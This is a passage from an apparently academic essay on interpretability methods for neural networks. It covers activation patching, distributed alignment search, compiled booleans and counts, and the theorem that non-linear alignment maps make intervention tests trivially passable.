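### Limiting the search to learned features

One reply to Newman is that only natural properties and relations should count. Hänni proposes a practical version of this reply, which is to consider only features that a trained network has learned. Training is more likely to give a language model a prominent feature for truth, which helps it to predict text, than one for questions that start with D. The average accuracy of 71.2 per cent in the original experiments supports this, because it would have been close to chance if every marking of the answers had been equally easy to find.

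However, restricting the search to linear probes does not restrict it to features the network has learned. 600 training questions give 1,200 lists of activations. If each list has 4,096 numbers, a linear probe has more weights than conditions to meet, and barring coincidences it can fit almost any pattern of answers to those questions. In practice, training favours patterns along which the activations vary a lot. In the data of Ying and colleagues, the variation was concentrated in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. The search is therefore strongly biased towards prominent patterns, whether or not they correspond to truth.

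A proper restriction would need a list of the features the network actually computes with, and Hänni acknowledges that nobody has one. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to produce this list, but Barin-Pacela and colleagues found wrong directions in the dictionaries they learn, which suggests that these dictionaries can't yet serve as the list.

Even a perfect list would probably contain several features that behave like truth. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such features would satisfy any consistency condition that the model's own knowledge satisfies, because the beliefs of a sensible character are coherent too. They expect there to be many of these features, which would make it hard to check each one. Their experiments with Alice are only suggestive on this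 point, because it is unclear what those probes detected.

Restricting the search to learned features answers the extreme form of Newman's objection, because it leaves far fewer candidates than all possible markings, but it still leaves more than one. Hänni says the search succeeds only if every other candidate that is at least as natural for the model violates the relations, and nobody has found relations that achieve this for truth. A few labels can rule out particular candidates, but using them means relying again on somebody who knows the answers.

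The relations in these searches also leave out part of a concept's role. They all hold between a feature's values on different inputs, so they concern when a state occurs, not how the network uses it. A feature that nothing else in the network uses could satisfy all of them. Hänni is willing to accept such a feature if the aim is only to interpret the model. But Church's "true" is defined by its effect on what happens next, and testing for that effect requires changing the feature, for instance by an interchange intervention, and observing the output.

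## Testing a boolean or a count inside a network by intervention

In an interchange intervention, which many researchers call activation patching, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, the base and the source, copies some activations from the source run into the base run, and lets the base run continue. If those activations carry a boolean, the base run should behave as if its boolean had the source's value, while everything else about the base input stays the same. He and colleagues located parity this way in their small recurrent networks.

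### A boolean in a small network

Consider a network that returns one of two numbers, x or y, depending on some condition. Halfway through, it holds a pair b, which is (1, 0) if the condition is true and (0, 1) if it is false. Its last step is

```
output = b₁x + b₂y
```

The pair (1, 0) gives x and the pair (0, 1) gives y, so b selects the first or the second option, as Church's booleans do. Here is an interchange intervention on b:

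| Run | b | x | y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (1, 0) | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Source | (0, 1) | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Base with the source's b | (0, 1) | 3 | 8 | 8 |

After the swap the network returns 8, the output of the base run's other branch. If the copied activations had carried the source's finished answer instead of the boolean, the network would have returned 2. A good test therefore uses inputs for which these two possibilities lead to different outputs.

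Scoring many swaps requires a proposed algorithm that predicts the result of each. The algorithm here computes a boolean and then uses it to choose between x and y. For each swap in the network, the experimenter replaces the base's boolean with the source's in the algorithm, then compares the algorithm's output with the network's. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the outputs match. If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy.

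A score of 0.5 for a boolean is usually not evidence that the network represents it, because swapping activations that have no effect on the output can give the same score. Such a swap leaves the output unchanged, as the algorithm predicts whenever the base and source inputs have the same value for the boolean. With random inputs, this happens about half the time. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) avoids the problem by concentrating on pairs of inputs for which the swap should change the output.

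Unlike a probe, the test also shows whether the network uses the activations. If the network had a second pair that always equalled b but whose outgoing weights were all zero, like those of the unused unit in the house-price example, swapping that pair would leave the output at 3.

### What the swap leaves out

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that an interchange intervention can only insert values that the network reaches on actual inputs. In the example, b is always (1, 0) or (0, 1), so no swap can show that setting b to (0.5, 0.5) would give 5.5, which is neither branch's output.

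Their own example is a ReLU network that checks whether two inputs are equal. Its first layer includes the units

```
h₁ = r(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = r(x₂ − x₁)
```

If the inputs are equal, both units, h₁ and h₂, are 0. If one input is 1 and the other is 0, one unit is 1 and the other is 0. The alignment map, which translates activations into the algorithm's variables, therefore gives "equal" when h₁ = h₂. But the next layer uses only the sum of the two units. Inserting the pattern (1, 1) would make the alignment map give "equal", but the next layer would receive a sum of 2 instead of the 0 it always receives for equal inputs. No interchange intervention reveals this mismatch, because no input makes both units positive.

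Church's true returns the first of any two things, but the pair b has been tested only on the x and y that this network supplies. The swaps would miss a hidden exception, like that of the selector that looks for 7, unless one of them triggered it. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory behind these tests doesn't specify which interventions to evaluate. A perfect score on a sample of swaps shows agreement only on the inputs tested. It is still stronger evidence than the same score on ordinary questions, because the network had to respond correctly to combinations of activations that its own inputs may never have produced.

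### Distributed alignment search

The pair b had two units to itself, which made it easy to swap. Trained networks often spread a variable over units that also carry other things. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the difficulty with a network that computes "p and q". It receives each boolean as 1 or 0:

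```
h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q
output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8      (true if above 0)
```

The network gives the right answer for all four inputs. With p = 0, q = 1 as the base and p = 1, q = 1 as the source, an algorithm that stores p and q separately would return "true" if it received the source's p. But copying h₁ from the source, where it is 0.60, gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network outputs "false".

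The test fails because the weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, so each unit holds a mixture of p and q. Rotating the hidden layer back separates them:

```
y₁ =  0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = p
y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = q
```

Replacing y₁ with the source's value and then undoing the rotation changes the hidden units to 0.60 and 1.28. The output is 0.08, which counts as true, as the algorithm predicts. The network had stored p separately, but along a direction that didn't line up with either unit.

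Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by training. The researcher first chooses how many directions to assign to the variable. For each base and source, the method rotates both lists of activations, copies the assigned directions from the source to the base, rotates the result back, and lets the network finish:

```
new h = Q⁻¹[(1 − D)·Q·h(base) + D·Q·h(source)]
```

Q is the rotation, and D keeps the assigned directions and sets the rest to zero. The loss measures how far the network's output is from what the algorithm predicts after the same swap. Training adjusts Q to reduce this loss and keeps the network's weights fixed. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to Alpaca, a large language model.

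Geiger and colleagues tried it on a network that receives four objects, w, x, y and z, and must say whether the first pair and the second pair are alike in being equal or unequal. For instance, A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D both get the answer "true", but A, B, C, C gets "false". The trained network solved the task perfectly. For an algorithm that stores "w equals x" and "y equals z" as two booleans, the best rotation of the first layer reached an accuracy of 1.00. The best assignment of whole units to variables reached only 0.73. An algorithm that stores the identity of the first object and leaves the rest for the last step also solves the task, but it scored about 0.5. The answers alone could not have separated these algorithms. (All these scores are for the swaps that the researchers used to fit the rotation.)

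A network can score perfectly on an intervention test for a boolean without storing that boolean. In a second experiment, a language model judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. The proposed algorithm stores a boolean for whether the first word implies the second, as "taxi" implies "car". One layer gave a score of 1.00 for this boolean. But when Geiger and colleagues fitted a second rotation inside the directions they had found, they could swap the identity of a single word with an accuracy of 0.97 or 0.98. The directions stored the identities of both words rather than the boolean. Copying those identities from the source also transfers the boolean's value, because later layers can work out the relation from the words.

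The two equality booleans passed this further test. The same search inside the directions for "w equals x" scored about 0.5 for the identity of w, so the network had kept the result of the comparison and apparently dropped the identity of w. Without the second search, both cases would have looked like stored booleans. The difference is one of procedure, namely whether the network has already made the comparison at that layer or has only gathered the information needed to make it.

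The search can also, to some extent, create the behaviour it is meant to detect. Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks with random weights, which solved the equality task no better than chance. The search failed in small networks, but scores rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

### Booleans that a compiler puts there

In a trained network, nobody has an independent way to check whether an apparent boolean really is one. *Compiling to linear neurons* (Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues, 2025) presents Cajal, a small programming language with booleans, conditionals and functions, and a compiler that turns its programs into linear neurons, which compute only weighted sums. In the compiled network, the programmer knows which neurons hold a boolean because the compiler put it there.

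The compiler needs a code for true and false. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues first show why single numbers won't work, using 2 for true and 5 for false. A linear map from one number to one number can only multiply by a constant w. The function that returns its input is easy, with w = 1. But the function that always returns true needs a constant that satisfies

```
2w = 2     and     5w = 2
```

and no such constant exists. Negation fails as well, since it needs 2w = 5 and 5w = 2. Other pairs of numbers have the same problem, because on a single line, the result for one number fixes the result for every other.

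With two numbers per boolean, true can be (1, 0) and false (0, 1). These form a basis, which means that every pair is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way: (4, 8) is 4 times true plus 8 times false. One can choose any result for true and any result for false, and exactly one linear map gives both. The columns of its matrix are the two chosen results:

```
not           = | 0  1 |        always true = | 1  1 |
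                | 1  0 |                      | 0  0 |
```

The conditional "if b then M else N" compiles to b₁M + b₂N, the formula in the small network above. Both branches run, and b weights their results. An ordinary "if", which runs only one branch, would give the same answers as this formula when b is exactly true or false. But its output usually wouldn't change when b changed slightly, so training couldn't improve the part of the network that computes b.

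Velez-Ginorio and colleagues prove that the compiler is correct. The neurons for a complete program of boolean type output exactly (1, 0) if the program evaluates to true and exactly (0, 1) if it evaluates to false. A second theorem covers programs with inputs still to be filled in, provided the compiler also produced those inputs. It guarantees that the program and its network agree on all permitted inputs, which no finite set of swaps can guarantee for an arbitrary network.

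The theorem doesn't extend to the procedure a function follows. The compiler works out the matrix for a function by running its body on each basis vector, so "not (not x)" and "x" both become the matrix that leaves its input unchanged, with no record of the two negations.

The theorem also doesn't cover inputs from a trained network, which might be something like (1.3, 4.7). For example, Cajal doesn't allow programs to discard an input, so Church's false, λx.λy.y, becomes "if x then y else y", which compiles to x₁y + x₂y. The result is correctly y when x is a proper boolean, because the weights x₁ and x₂ add up to 1, but it is 6y when x is (1.3, 4.7).

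One of their experiments includes what is in effect an intervention on a boolean of known location. They trained a network to return an image of a handwritten 1 unchanged and to turn any other digit into a 1. A compiled conditional joined three paths, one of which had to learn whether the image was a 1. The trained network got one image of a 1 wrong. They looked at the two neurons that carried the condition and found that the network was treating the image as some other digit. When they changed those neurons to the values usual for a 1, the network returned the original image. The conditional therefore worked correctly, and the error came from the part of the network that set the boolean.

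### Learning to output a Church boolean

In another experiment, networks had to produce booleans in Church's form. The task was to look at two digits and answer yes if both were even or both were odd. In one design, two small networks each produced an ordinary Cajal boolean, on two output neurons, and a compiled program compared them. In the other, each network produced a Church-encoded boolean, which takes two booleans and returns one. Its output needs eight neurons, because there are four combinations of options and the result for each is a pair of numbers:

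| Options | true, true | true, false | false, true | false, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church's true | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Church's false | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

Velez-Ginorio and colleagues trained both designs on 30,000 pairs of images and tested them on 5,000, using four learning rates, four batch sizes and five random starts. The two designs performed about equally well. A version that replaced the compiled program with a trainable, randomly initialized matrix did slightly worse, and an ordinary network of about the same size generally did poorly.

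So networks can learn to supply a working boolean through Church's more demanding interface with no obvious drawback. The experiment doesn't establish that they learned Church's true and false, because it measured only the accuracy of the final answer. If both networks exchanged the two booleans, so that "odd" took the place of "even", every comparison would give the same result. Eight numbers that were right only for the options offered by the comparing program would score just as well. The eight neurons can represent all 16 functions from two booleans to one, including "and" and "or", so the type alone narrows the possibilities much less here than the type ∀α.α→α→α does in System F.

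### A compiled number

Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues (2025), in *Compiling to Recurrent Neurons*, added whole numbers to the language. The number n becomes a list with a 1 in the place for n and 0 everywhere else, so 0 is (1, 0, 0, …) and 2 is (0, 0, 1, …). To repeat a step f from a starting point s, the compiled network computes a weighted sum of every stage:

```
n₀·s + n₁·f(s) + n₂·f(f(s)) + ...
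```

For the number 2, every term except f(f(s)) is zero. In their example, f turns (u, v) into (2v, 3u) and s is (1, 0). The stages s, f(s) and f(f(s)) are then (1, 0), (0, 3) and (6, 0), so the number 2 gives (6, 0). If f is "not" and s is "true", the same network carries out the bit-flipping procedure for parity.

A compiled number is therefore very nearly a Church numeral. It applies any step n times, provided the step is linear, and a correctness theorem guarantees the result. As with booleans, the guarantee doesn't cover improper inputs. For example, the list (7, 8, 9) gives (61, 24), which no number of repetitions would produce.

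The researchers used the construction in a network that had to learn to recognise the digit n in an image and blur the image vertically n times. This network succeeded, while an ordinary convolutional network, a standard design for images, blurred digits more uniformly. But a version with a random trainable matrix in place of the compiled repetition did about as well, so good results on this task are not evidence that a network repeats a step n times.

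### Counts in networks that nobody programmed

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for counts that had emerged during training. Their networks received a row of up to 20 "demonstration" tokens, then a trigger, and had to output the same number of response tokens followed by an end marker. No token stood for a number, and training left out the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17. The "multi-object" task had three kinds of demonstration token and a separate response token, while the "same-object" task used the same token for demonstration and response.

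They trained GRUs and LSTMs (two kinds of recurrent network) and small two-layer transformers, and analysed only the networks that were more than 99 per cent accurate.

One proposed algorithm keeps a single count, which goes up with each demonstration and down with each response, and ends the sequence at zero. Another keeps two counts, one of demonstrations and one of responses, and stops when they are equal. Both give the right answers. A swap of the single count looks like this, with D for a demonstration, T for the trigger and R for a response:

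```
source so far:             start D D D      count 3
base so far:               start D T R      count 0
correct without the swap:  end
correct after the swap:    R R R end
```

The researchers learned each rotation from 10,000 swaps and tested it on new ones. A swap counted as correct only if the network produced exactly the right number of responses and then stopped. The table gives the accuracies:

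| Proposed variable | GRU, multi-object | GRU, same-object | LSTM, multi-object | LSTM, same-object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single count | 0.946 | 0.370 | 0.993 | 0.958 |
| Count of demonstrations | 0.481 | 0.250 | 0.542 | 0.860 |
| Count of responses | 0.417 | 0.402 | 0.537 | 0.801 |

This is good evidence that the multi-object recurrent networks use a single count. In the example above, the count was taken from a run that was still counting up, and it works in a run that is counting down, so both phases use the same count.

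GRUs trained on the same-object task, a slight variant, performed just as well, but neither algorithm fitted them well under a rotation. In one of them, the state moved along a line in the same direction during both phases, and its speed during the responses depended on how many tokens the network had seen. Grant and colleagues wrote a third algorithm that works this way, but it reached an accuracy of only 0.581. An alignment map that could stretch as well as rotate raised the accuracy for the single count to 0.991. It also raised the accuracy for both of the rival algorithm's counts above 0.97, so the high score is weak evidence of which algorithm the network follows.

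The study also shows that correlations can be misleading. In one LSTM with 20 units, the activity of two units closely tracked the count, but swapping both produced the right behaviour only 39.9 per cent of the time. The errors followed no consistent pattern, such as being off by one.

Even the successful counts did not behave exactly like numbers in a program, because swaps failed more often when the numbers were large or far apart. People show similar effects when they compare quantities, but the cause here may simply be that small numbers were more common in the data used to train the networks and to find the rotation.

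### Transformers without a running count

The transformers scored only 0.11 to 0.13 for the single count. Grant and colleagues argue that transformers this shallow could not have kept a single count. A recurrent network updates its state at every token, so it can add 1 twenty times in a row. In a transformer, information passes between positions only through attention, and each layer's attention uses the results of the layer below. If each new total is computed from the previous one, each step needs another layer, so two layers cannot carry a total through 20 steps.

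The transformers seem instead to recount at each response, looking back over the sequence and adding +1 for each demonstration and −1 for each response. To test this, the researchers replaced the whole first-layer state at the latest position with the state from another sequence. A network that kept its count there should then have followed the other sequence. In 96.4 per cent of cases, the transformers continued as they would have without the replacement. Swapping the contribution of a single token had an accuracy of 0.80. This rose to 0.935 for transformers trained with meaningless tokens mixed in, which prevented them from relying on position instead of quantity.

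All these networks give nearly perfect answers for quantities up to 20, but their procedures differ. The recurrent networks carry a number forward, while the transformers recompute it each time.

### How these counts differ from Church numerals

A Church numeral must repeat any operation it is given. The count in a recurrent network controls only one visible action, the output of response tokens, and the network has no input for supplying a different operation. The repetition also comes from running the network once per token, not from the count. At each response, the network lowers the count by one and checks whether it has reached zero.

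That is closer to Scott's interface than to Church's, so these networks could still have numbers even if they fail to repeat arbitrary operations. But the swaps show only that a state makes the network produce three more response tokens, which isn't enough to conclude that the network contains a 3.

To find out whether one count drives several actions, one would need a network that does several things with the same quantity. For example, after seeing n items it might receive an instruction to output A n times, to output B n times, to name the number, or to say whether it is even. The test would then have three steps:

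1. Learn the rotation using only one action, such as repeating A.
2. Keep the rotation fixed and swap the count while the network performs the other actions, including swaps from a run with one instruction to a run with another.
3. Search inside the chosen directions for a smaller set that changes one action and leaves the others alone.

If accuracy stays high in the second step, the count's effect is not tied to repeating A. The third step is necessary because a set of 64 directions could hold four separate counts of 16 directions each, one for each action, and a swap would move all four together. The search that split the supposed boolean into two words used the same idea. Passing the test would only show that the count works with the actions tested, whereas Church's definition covers all operations. An action the network learned later, with the rotation still fixed, would test that generality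 better.

Apparently nobody has tested by intervention whether a network that has to do several number tasks uses one count for all of them or several. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, comes closest, with a method for swapping variables between networks. One network learned to match a quantity, another to give its remainder on division by 4, and another to round it to the nearest multiple of 3. Grant reports that recurrent networks can encode numbers differently depending on the task. But each network learned only one task, so the result doesn't show what a network that had to do all three would use.

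Experiments on large language models have also tested a single use of the count. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined six models with 20 to 120 billion parameters as they counted items in a prompt. In three of them, shifting activations along the directions that carried the count changed the numerical answer by 0.2 to 0.5 for a shift equivalent to one item, while random shifts of the same size had little effect. In the other three, the answer did not change. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) moved counting states between runs in which models listed items one at a time in their written reasoning. The transferred states influenced how the listing continued, but this cannot show that the count alone was responsible, because the states also carried the content of the records.

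## Why many algorithms can pass the same intervention tests

In some of the counting networks, a more flexible alignment map made the test worse at distinguishing two rival algorithms. A 2025 paper proves that if the map can take any form, every algorithm that gives the right answers will pass. Another paper from that year finds tens of thousands of acceptable explanations in one tiny network, even with very simple maps.

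### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the theory behind interchange interventions. It treats the network and the proposed algorithm as two causal models, each a set of variables with rules that set the value of one variable from the values of others. An intervention overrides a rule and holds its variable at a chosen value. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, under some translation from network states to algorithm states, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same state as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the algorithm.

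In the strictest version, each variable of the algorithm has its own set of units. A looser version first applies an alignment map to each layer's activations, then gives each variable its own share of the resulting numbers. The map must be reversible because the altered numbers have to be converted back into activations. Distributed alignment search uses only rotations, but the definition allows any reversible map.

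Geiger and colleagues, in their 2025 essay on computational explanation, describe a circuit that shows what this freedom permits. The task is again to say whether two pairs of objects are alike in being equal or unequal. The proposed algorithm stores b₁ (whether the first pair match) and b₂ (whether the second pair match), then compares them. The circuit works differently:

```
d₁ = whether the first pair match
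d₂ = the final answer, worked out directly from all four objects
output = d₂
```

Nothing in the circuit uses d₁, so swapping d₁ alone never changes the output. But consider this alignment map and its reverse:

```
map:       b₁ = d₁      b₂ = whether d₁ and d₂ are equal
reverse:   d₁ = b₁      d₂ = whether b₁ and b₂ are equal
```

The map gives the right value of b₂ for every input. Here is what happens when someone swaps b₁:

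| Run | Objects | b₁ | b₂ | d₂ and output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A, A, B, B | yes | yes | yes |
| Source | A, B, C, D | no | no | yes |
| Base with the source's b₁ | | no | yes | no |

The output after the swap matches the algorithm's prediction and differs from the outputs of both original runs. The circuit passes every such test, although it never compares b₁ with b₂. The reverse map compares them and writes the result into d₂.

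No linear map can do this. Suppose two runs give the same answer but differ in whether the first pair match. A swap through a linear map would shift d₂ by the same amount whether that answer was yes or no, but the algorithm requires the swap to turn a yes into a no and a no into a yes.

### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general result of this kind. Given any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it, some alignment map makes the algorithm pass every interchange intervention on the network. The proof needs five assumptions:

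1. One could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and of digital images.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations. ReLUs can break this condition, but the researchers prove that transformers with random weights meet it with probability 1, if one ignores rounding.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activations that would make the rest of the network give that answer. Language models with large vocabularies could fail this condition in theory, but they seem to meet it in practice.
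4. The network is big enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

The proof depends on there being far more patterns of activations than inputs. Activations can be any real numbers, and nobody can list the real numbers one by one, so unused patterns always remain. The alignment map turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers. It can choose them so that each number on its own identifies the input, like a serial number. Suppose the algorithm has one variable, and the first number in the new list stands for it:

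```
ordinary run of input 12:          (12, 12)  ↔  the activations for input 12
ordinary run of input 45:          (45, 45)  ↔  the activations for input 45
input 12 with 45's variable:       (45, 12)  ↔  unused activations that lead to

the answer the algorithm predicts
```

In an ordinary run, the map and its reverse cancel out, so the network runs as before. A swap produces a list with two different serial numbers, which never occurs in an ordinary run, so the map can turn it into any unused activations. The two serial numbers identify both inputs, and therefore determine what the algorithm would output after the same swap. By the third assumption, some activations make the network produce that output, and the map turns the list into those. For an algorithm with variables in several layers, the proof repeats the construction at each layer and uses the spare units to record earlier swaps.

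The map is in effect a lookup table like Block's, with an entry for every possible swap. After a swap, the network only has to output the answer the map selected.

Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised an earlier version of this problem. They argued that the claim that a system implements a computation is trivial if implementation requires only some mapping from physical states to computational ones. Newman's objection to Russell has much the same form. David Chalmers replied to Putnam and Searle by requiring that separate parts of the system correspond to separate parts of the computation, with matching causal relations between them. Geiger and colleagues regard the new theorem as an even stronger triviality argument, because causal abstraction already requires this kind of match and the theorem still applies.

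### Untrained networks that pass

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing flexibility and scored them by interchange-intervention accuracy on new examples. The simplest maps assigned whole units to variables, the next were essentially rotations, and the most flexible were reversible neural networks with several layers.

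The first experiment used the two-pairs task and a trained three-layer network. With rotations, the score for the algorithm that stores both equality booleans was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which seemed to show where the booleans were. With the flexible map, the score was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence of their location.

They then used a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task. The most flexible map still reached over 80 per cent accuracy at the first layer. As training went on, simpler maps reached high scores too.

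The algorithm that stores the identity of the first object scored only about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the flexible map was too small for this algorithm, because the activations seemed to encode the object's identity.

The second task used Pythia, a family of language models that researchers can study at many stages of training. In each prompt, one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm stores a single boolean, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. It then uses this value like a Church boolean, to choose between the two names.

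With a flexible map, the algorithm perfectly fitted models with random weights at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. It also fitted, though less closely, the trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. The researchers suggest that the activations of these small models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, making the information in them harder to access.

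The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect later. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's performance.

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover the results for networks that can't. The proof needs this assumption for runs in which the swap changes nothing, because the network must then produce the right answer without help from the map. When the base and source inputs differ, the map can supply the answer, so a network that always fails the task could still pass nearly every swap.

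### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found rival explanations without using elaborate maps. They trained networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network that computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, so it gives the parity of a two-bit string. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output.

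Many formulas compute XOR. For example:

```
(p or q) and not (p and q)
(p and not q) or (q and not p)
```

The two formulas give the same output for every input but have different intermediate values. The researchers counted 56 XOR formulas built from "and", "or" and "not" that a network of this depth could implement.

One way to explain a network is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own, and then work out what each unit in the circuit does. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled the units with logic gates in every way consistent with the activations, and found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit.

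A unit can have more than one label because someone has to decide where "false" ends and "true" begins. Suppose a unit simply adds its two inputs:

| p | q | Activation | Boundary at 0.5 | Boundary at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | false | false |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | true | false |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | true | false |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | true | true |

The unit computes "p or q" with the lower boundary and "p and q" with the higher one. The rest of the circuit rules out some of these choices but usually leaves many. The count ignores relabellings that only exchange true and false, so none of the 535.8 come from the swap that affects Church's booleans. It also leaves out gates spread over several units, so the full number would be higher.

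The other way to explain a network is to propose an algorithm and search for units that behave like its variables under interchange interventions. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms for XOR, and for both they found ways to match variables to units with perfect accuracy. There were 159 such matches in total, excluding any that could be extended to another perfect match.

They then trained networks of different widths on various logic gates. The number of explanations grew quickly:

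| Median number of explanations | Two units per hidden layer | Five units per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Starting from algorithms | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect match between an algorithm and their units, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. The numbers for circuits are lower bounds, because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network.

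Networks that had to compute several gates at once from the same two inputs had fewer explanations, although the decrease was not significant beyond four gates. A network with more to do probably has less spare capacity for alternatives. This gives some support for testing a count in a network that uses it for several tasks.

The problem also appeared in a larger network that Méloux and colleagues trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

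These numbers overstate the disagreement about procedure. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations, but a network with spare capacity may compute the same gate twice. The two XOR algorithms are a more serious case because they describe different procedures. Testing more inputs can't decide between them, since XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added. The network might also compute the intermediate values of both algorithms, in which case it would be wrong to insist that it uses only one.

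### Allowing only linear maps

The obvious response to the theorem is to allow only linear maps, which would exclude the trick in the equality circuit. There is some reason to expect networks to store variables linearly, because units take weighted sums, and a weighted sum can easily extract a variable that lies along a direction. Geiger and colleagues list many tasks for which researchers have found linear codes in language models, including arithmetic and sentiment analysis. When they wrote, they knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable nonlinearly.

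Small networks sometimes learn nonlinear representations. Geiger and colleagues describe recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. The direction of a vector encoded the symbol, and its size encoded the symbol's position. If the same symbol occurred twice, the two vectors lay on the same line and differed only in size, so a linear map couldn't separate them.

A test restricted to linear maps can't discover how a network encodes a concept, because the restriction presupposes a linear encoding. If no linear map works, the network may lack the variable or may store it in another form. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust the linear results for Pythia because those scores tracked the model's performance, but they say they can't justify this formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even linear maps can learn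 part of the task.

Sutter and colleagues compare the problem to the older argument about how powerful a probe should be. Several proposals, including Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, failed to settle that argument. Sutter and colleagues recommend using linear maps if there is reason to believe the features are linear, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

The restriction also does nothing about the XOR network, where whole units were enough to produce rival explanations.

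### Testing on new inputs

The map in the theorem is an extreme case of overfitting, because it needs an entry for every swap. One could therefore require a map to work on inputs unlike those used to find it. Sutter and colleagues tried this with the task about giving, and the flexible map's accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. But the same kind of map generalised well to new sentences with familiar names, so the result depends on how different the new inputs are.

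Geiger and colleagues make generalisation central to their account of explanation. They imagine a child who can do the two-pairs task with shapes and faces. If she compares the two objects in each pair and then compares the results, she should do just as well when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces. An explanation that covers only the original pictures gives no reason to expect this. They also cite experiments by Huang and colleagues, in which locating a variable with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task. A variant might, for example, give a price in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

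Geiger and colleagues concede much to the theorem. They accept that the network implements the algorithm even when the map is bizarre, because an experimenter can use the map to produce every effect the algorithm predicts. They deny only that every such implementation is explanatory. So "this network implements that algorithm" becomes a weak claim, and its usefulness depends on what people want to predict. Geiger and colleagues also write that Sutter's team found the required maps strikingly difficult to learn. That is true of the algorithm that stores the first object's identity, but the maps for the equality booleans were easy to learn.

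Requiring a map to generalise also doesn't exclude every misleading map. The map for the equality circuit is a short rule that works for all inputs, even though d₁ has no effect on the circuit's output. We can detect this by removing d₁ and seeing that the output stays the same.

### Treating many circuits as one mechanism

The many circuits in a network may just be different samples of one mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word from earlier in a random sequence, a task induction heads perform. The researchers split the vocabulary into four bands by word frequency and added a mixed control set.

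They found circuits with an automatic method that removes connections one at a time and keeps only those whose removal noticeably changes the output. Three runs for each of the five conditions in each model produced 75 circuits.

Two circuits from different bands shared an average of 76 per cent of their combined connections in the smallest model, but only 37 per cent in the largest. Repeating the search on the same band produced circuits that varied almost as much.

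The circuits were much more alike in function. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuits improved performance on the other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as on that band. In the four larger models, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal states between bands also indicated that the states were interchangeable.

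The researchers checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to give a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, they removed components directly and confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the network. The method then found differences in both structure and function.

Some evidence counts against complete equivalence. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1 per cent accurate on common words, but circuits found with common words were only 71.7 per cent accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller size of the circuits for common words. Their explanation seems plausible, since the pattern did not appear in a second task, on grammatical agreement.

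On this view, a published circuit is one member of a family, and researchers should not treat its particular connections as the mechanism. The connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14 to 71 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy on their own. The study did not look for differences between positions in the text or between features inside a component, so circuits that can replace one another could still follow different steps at that level of detail.

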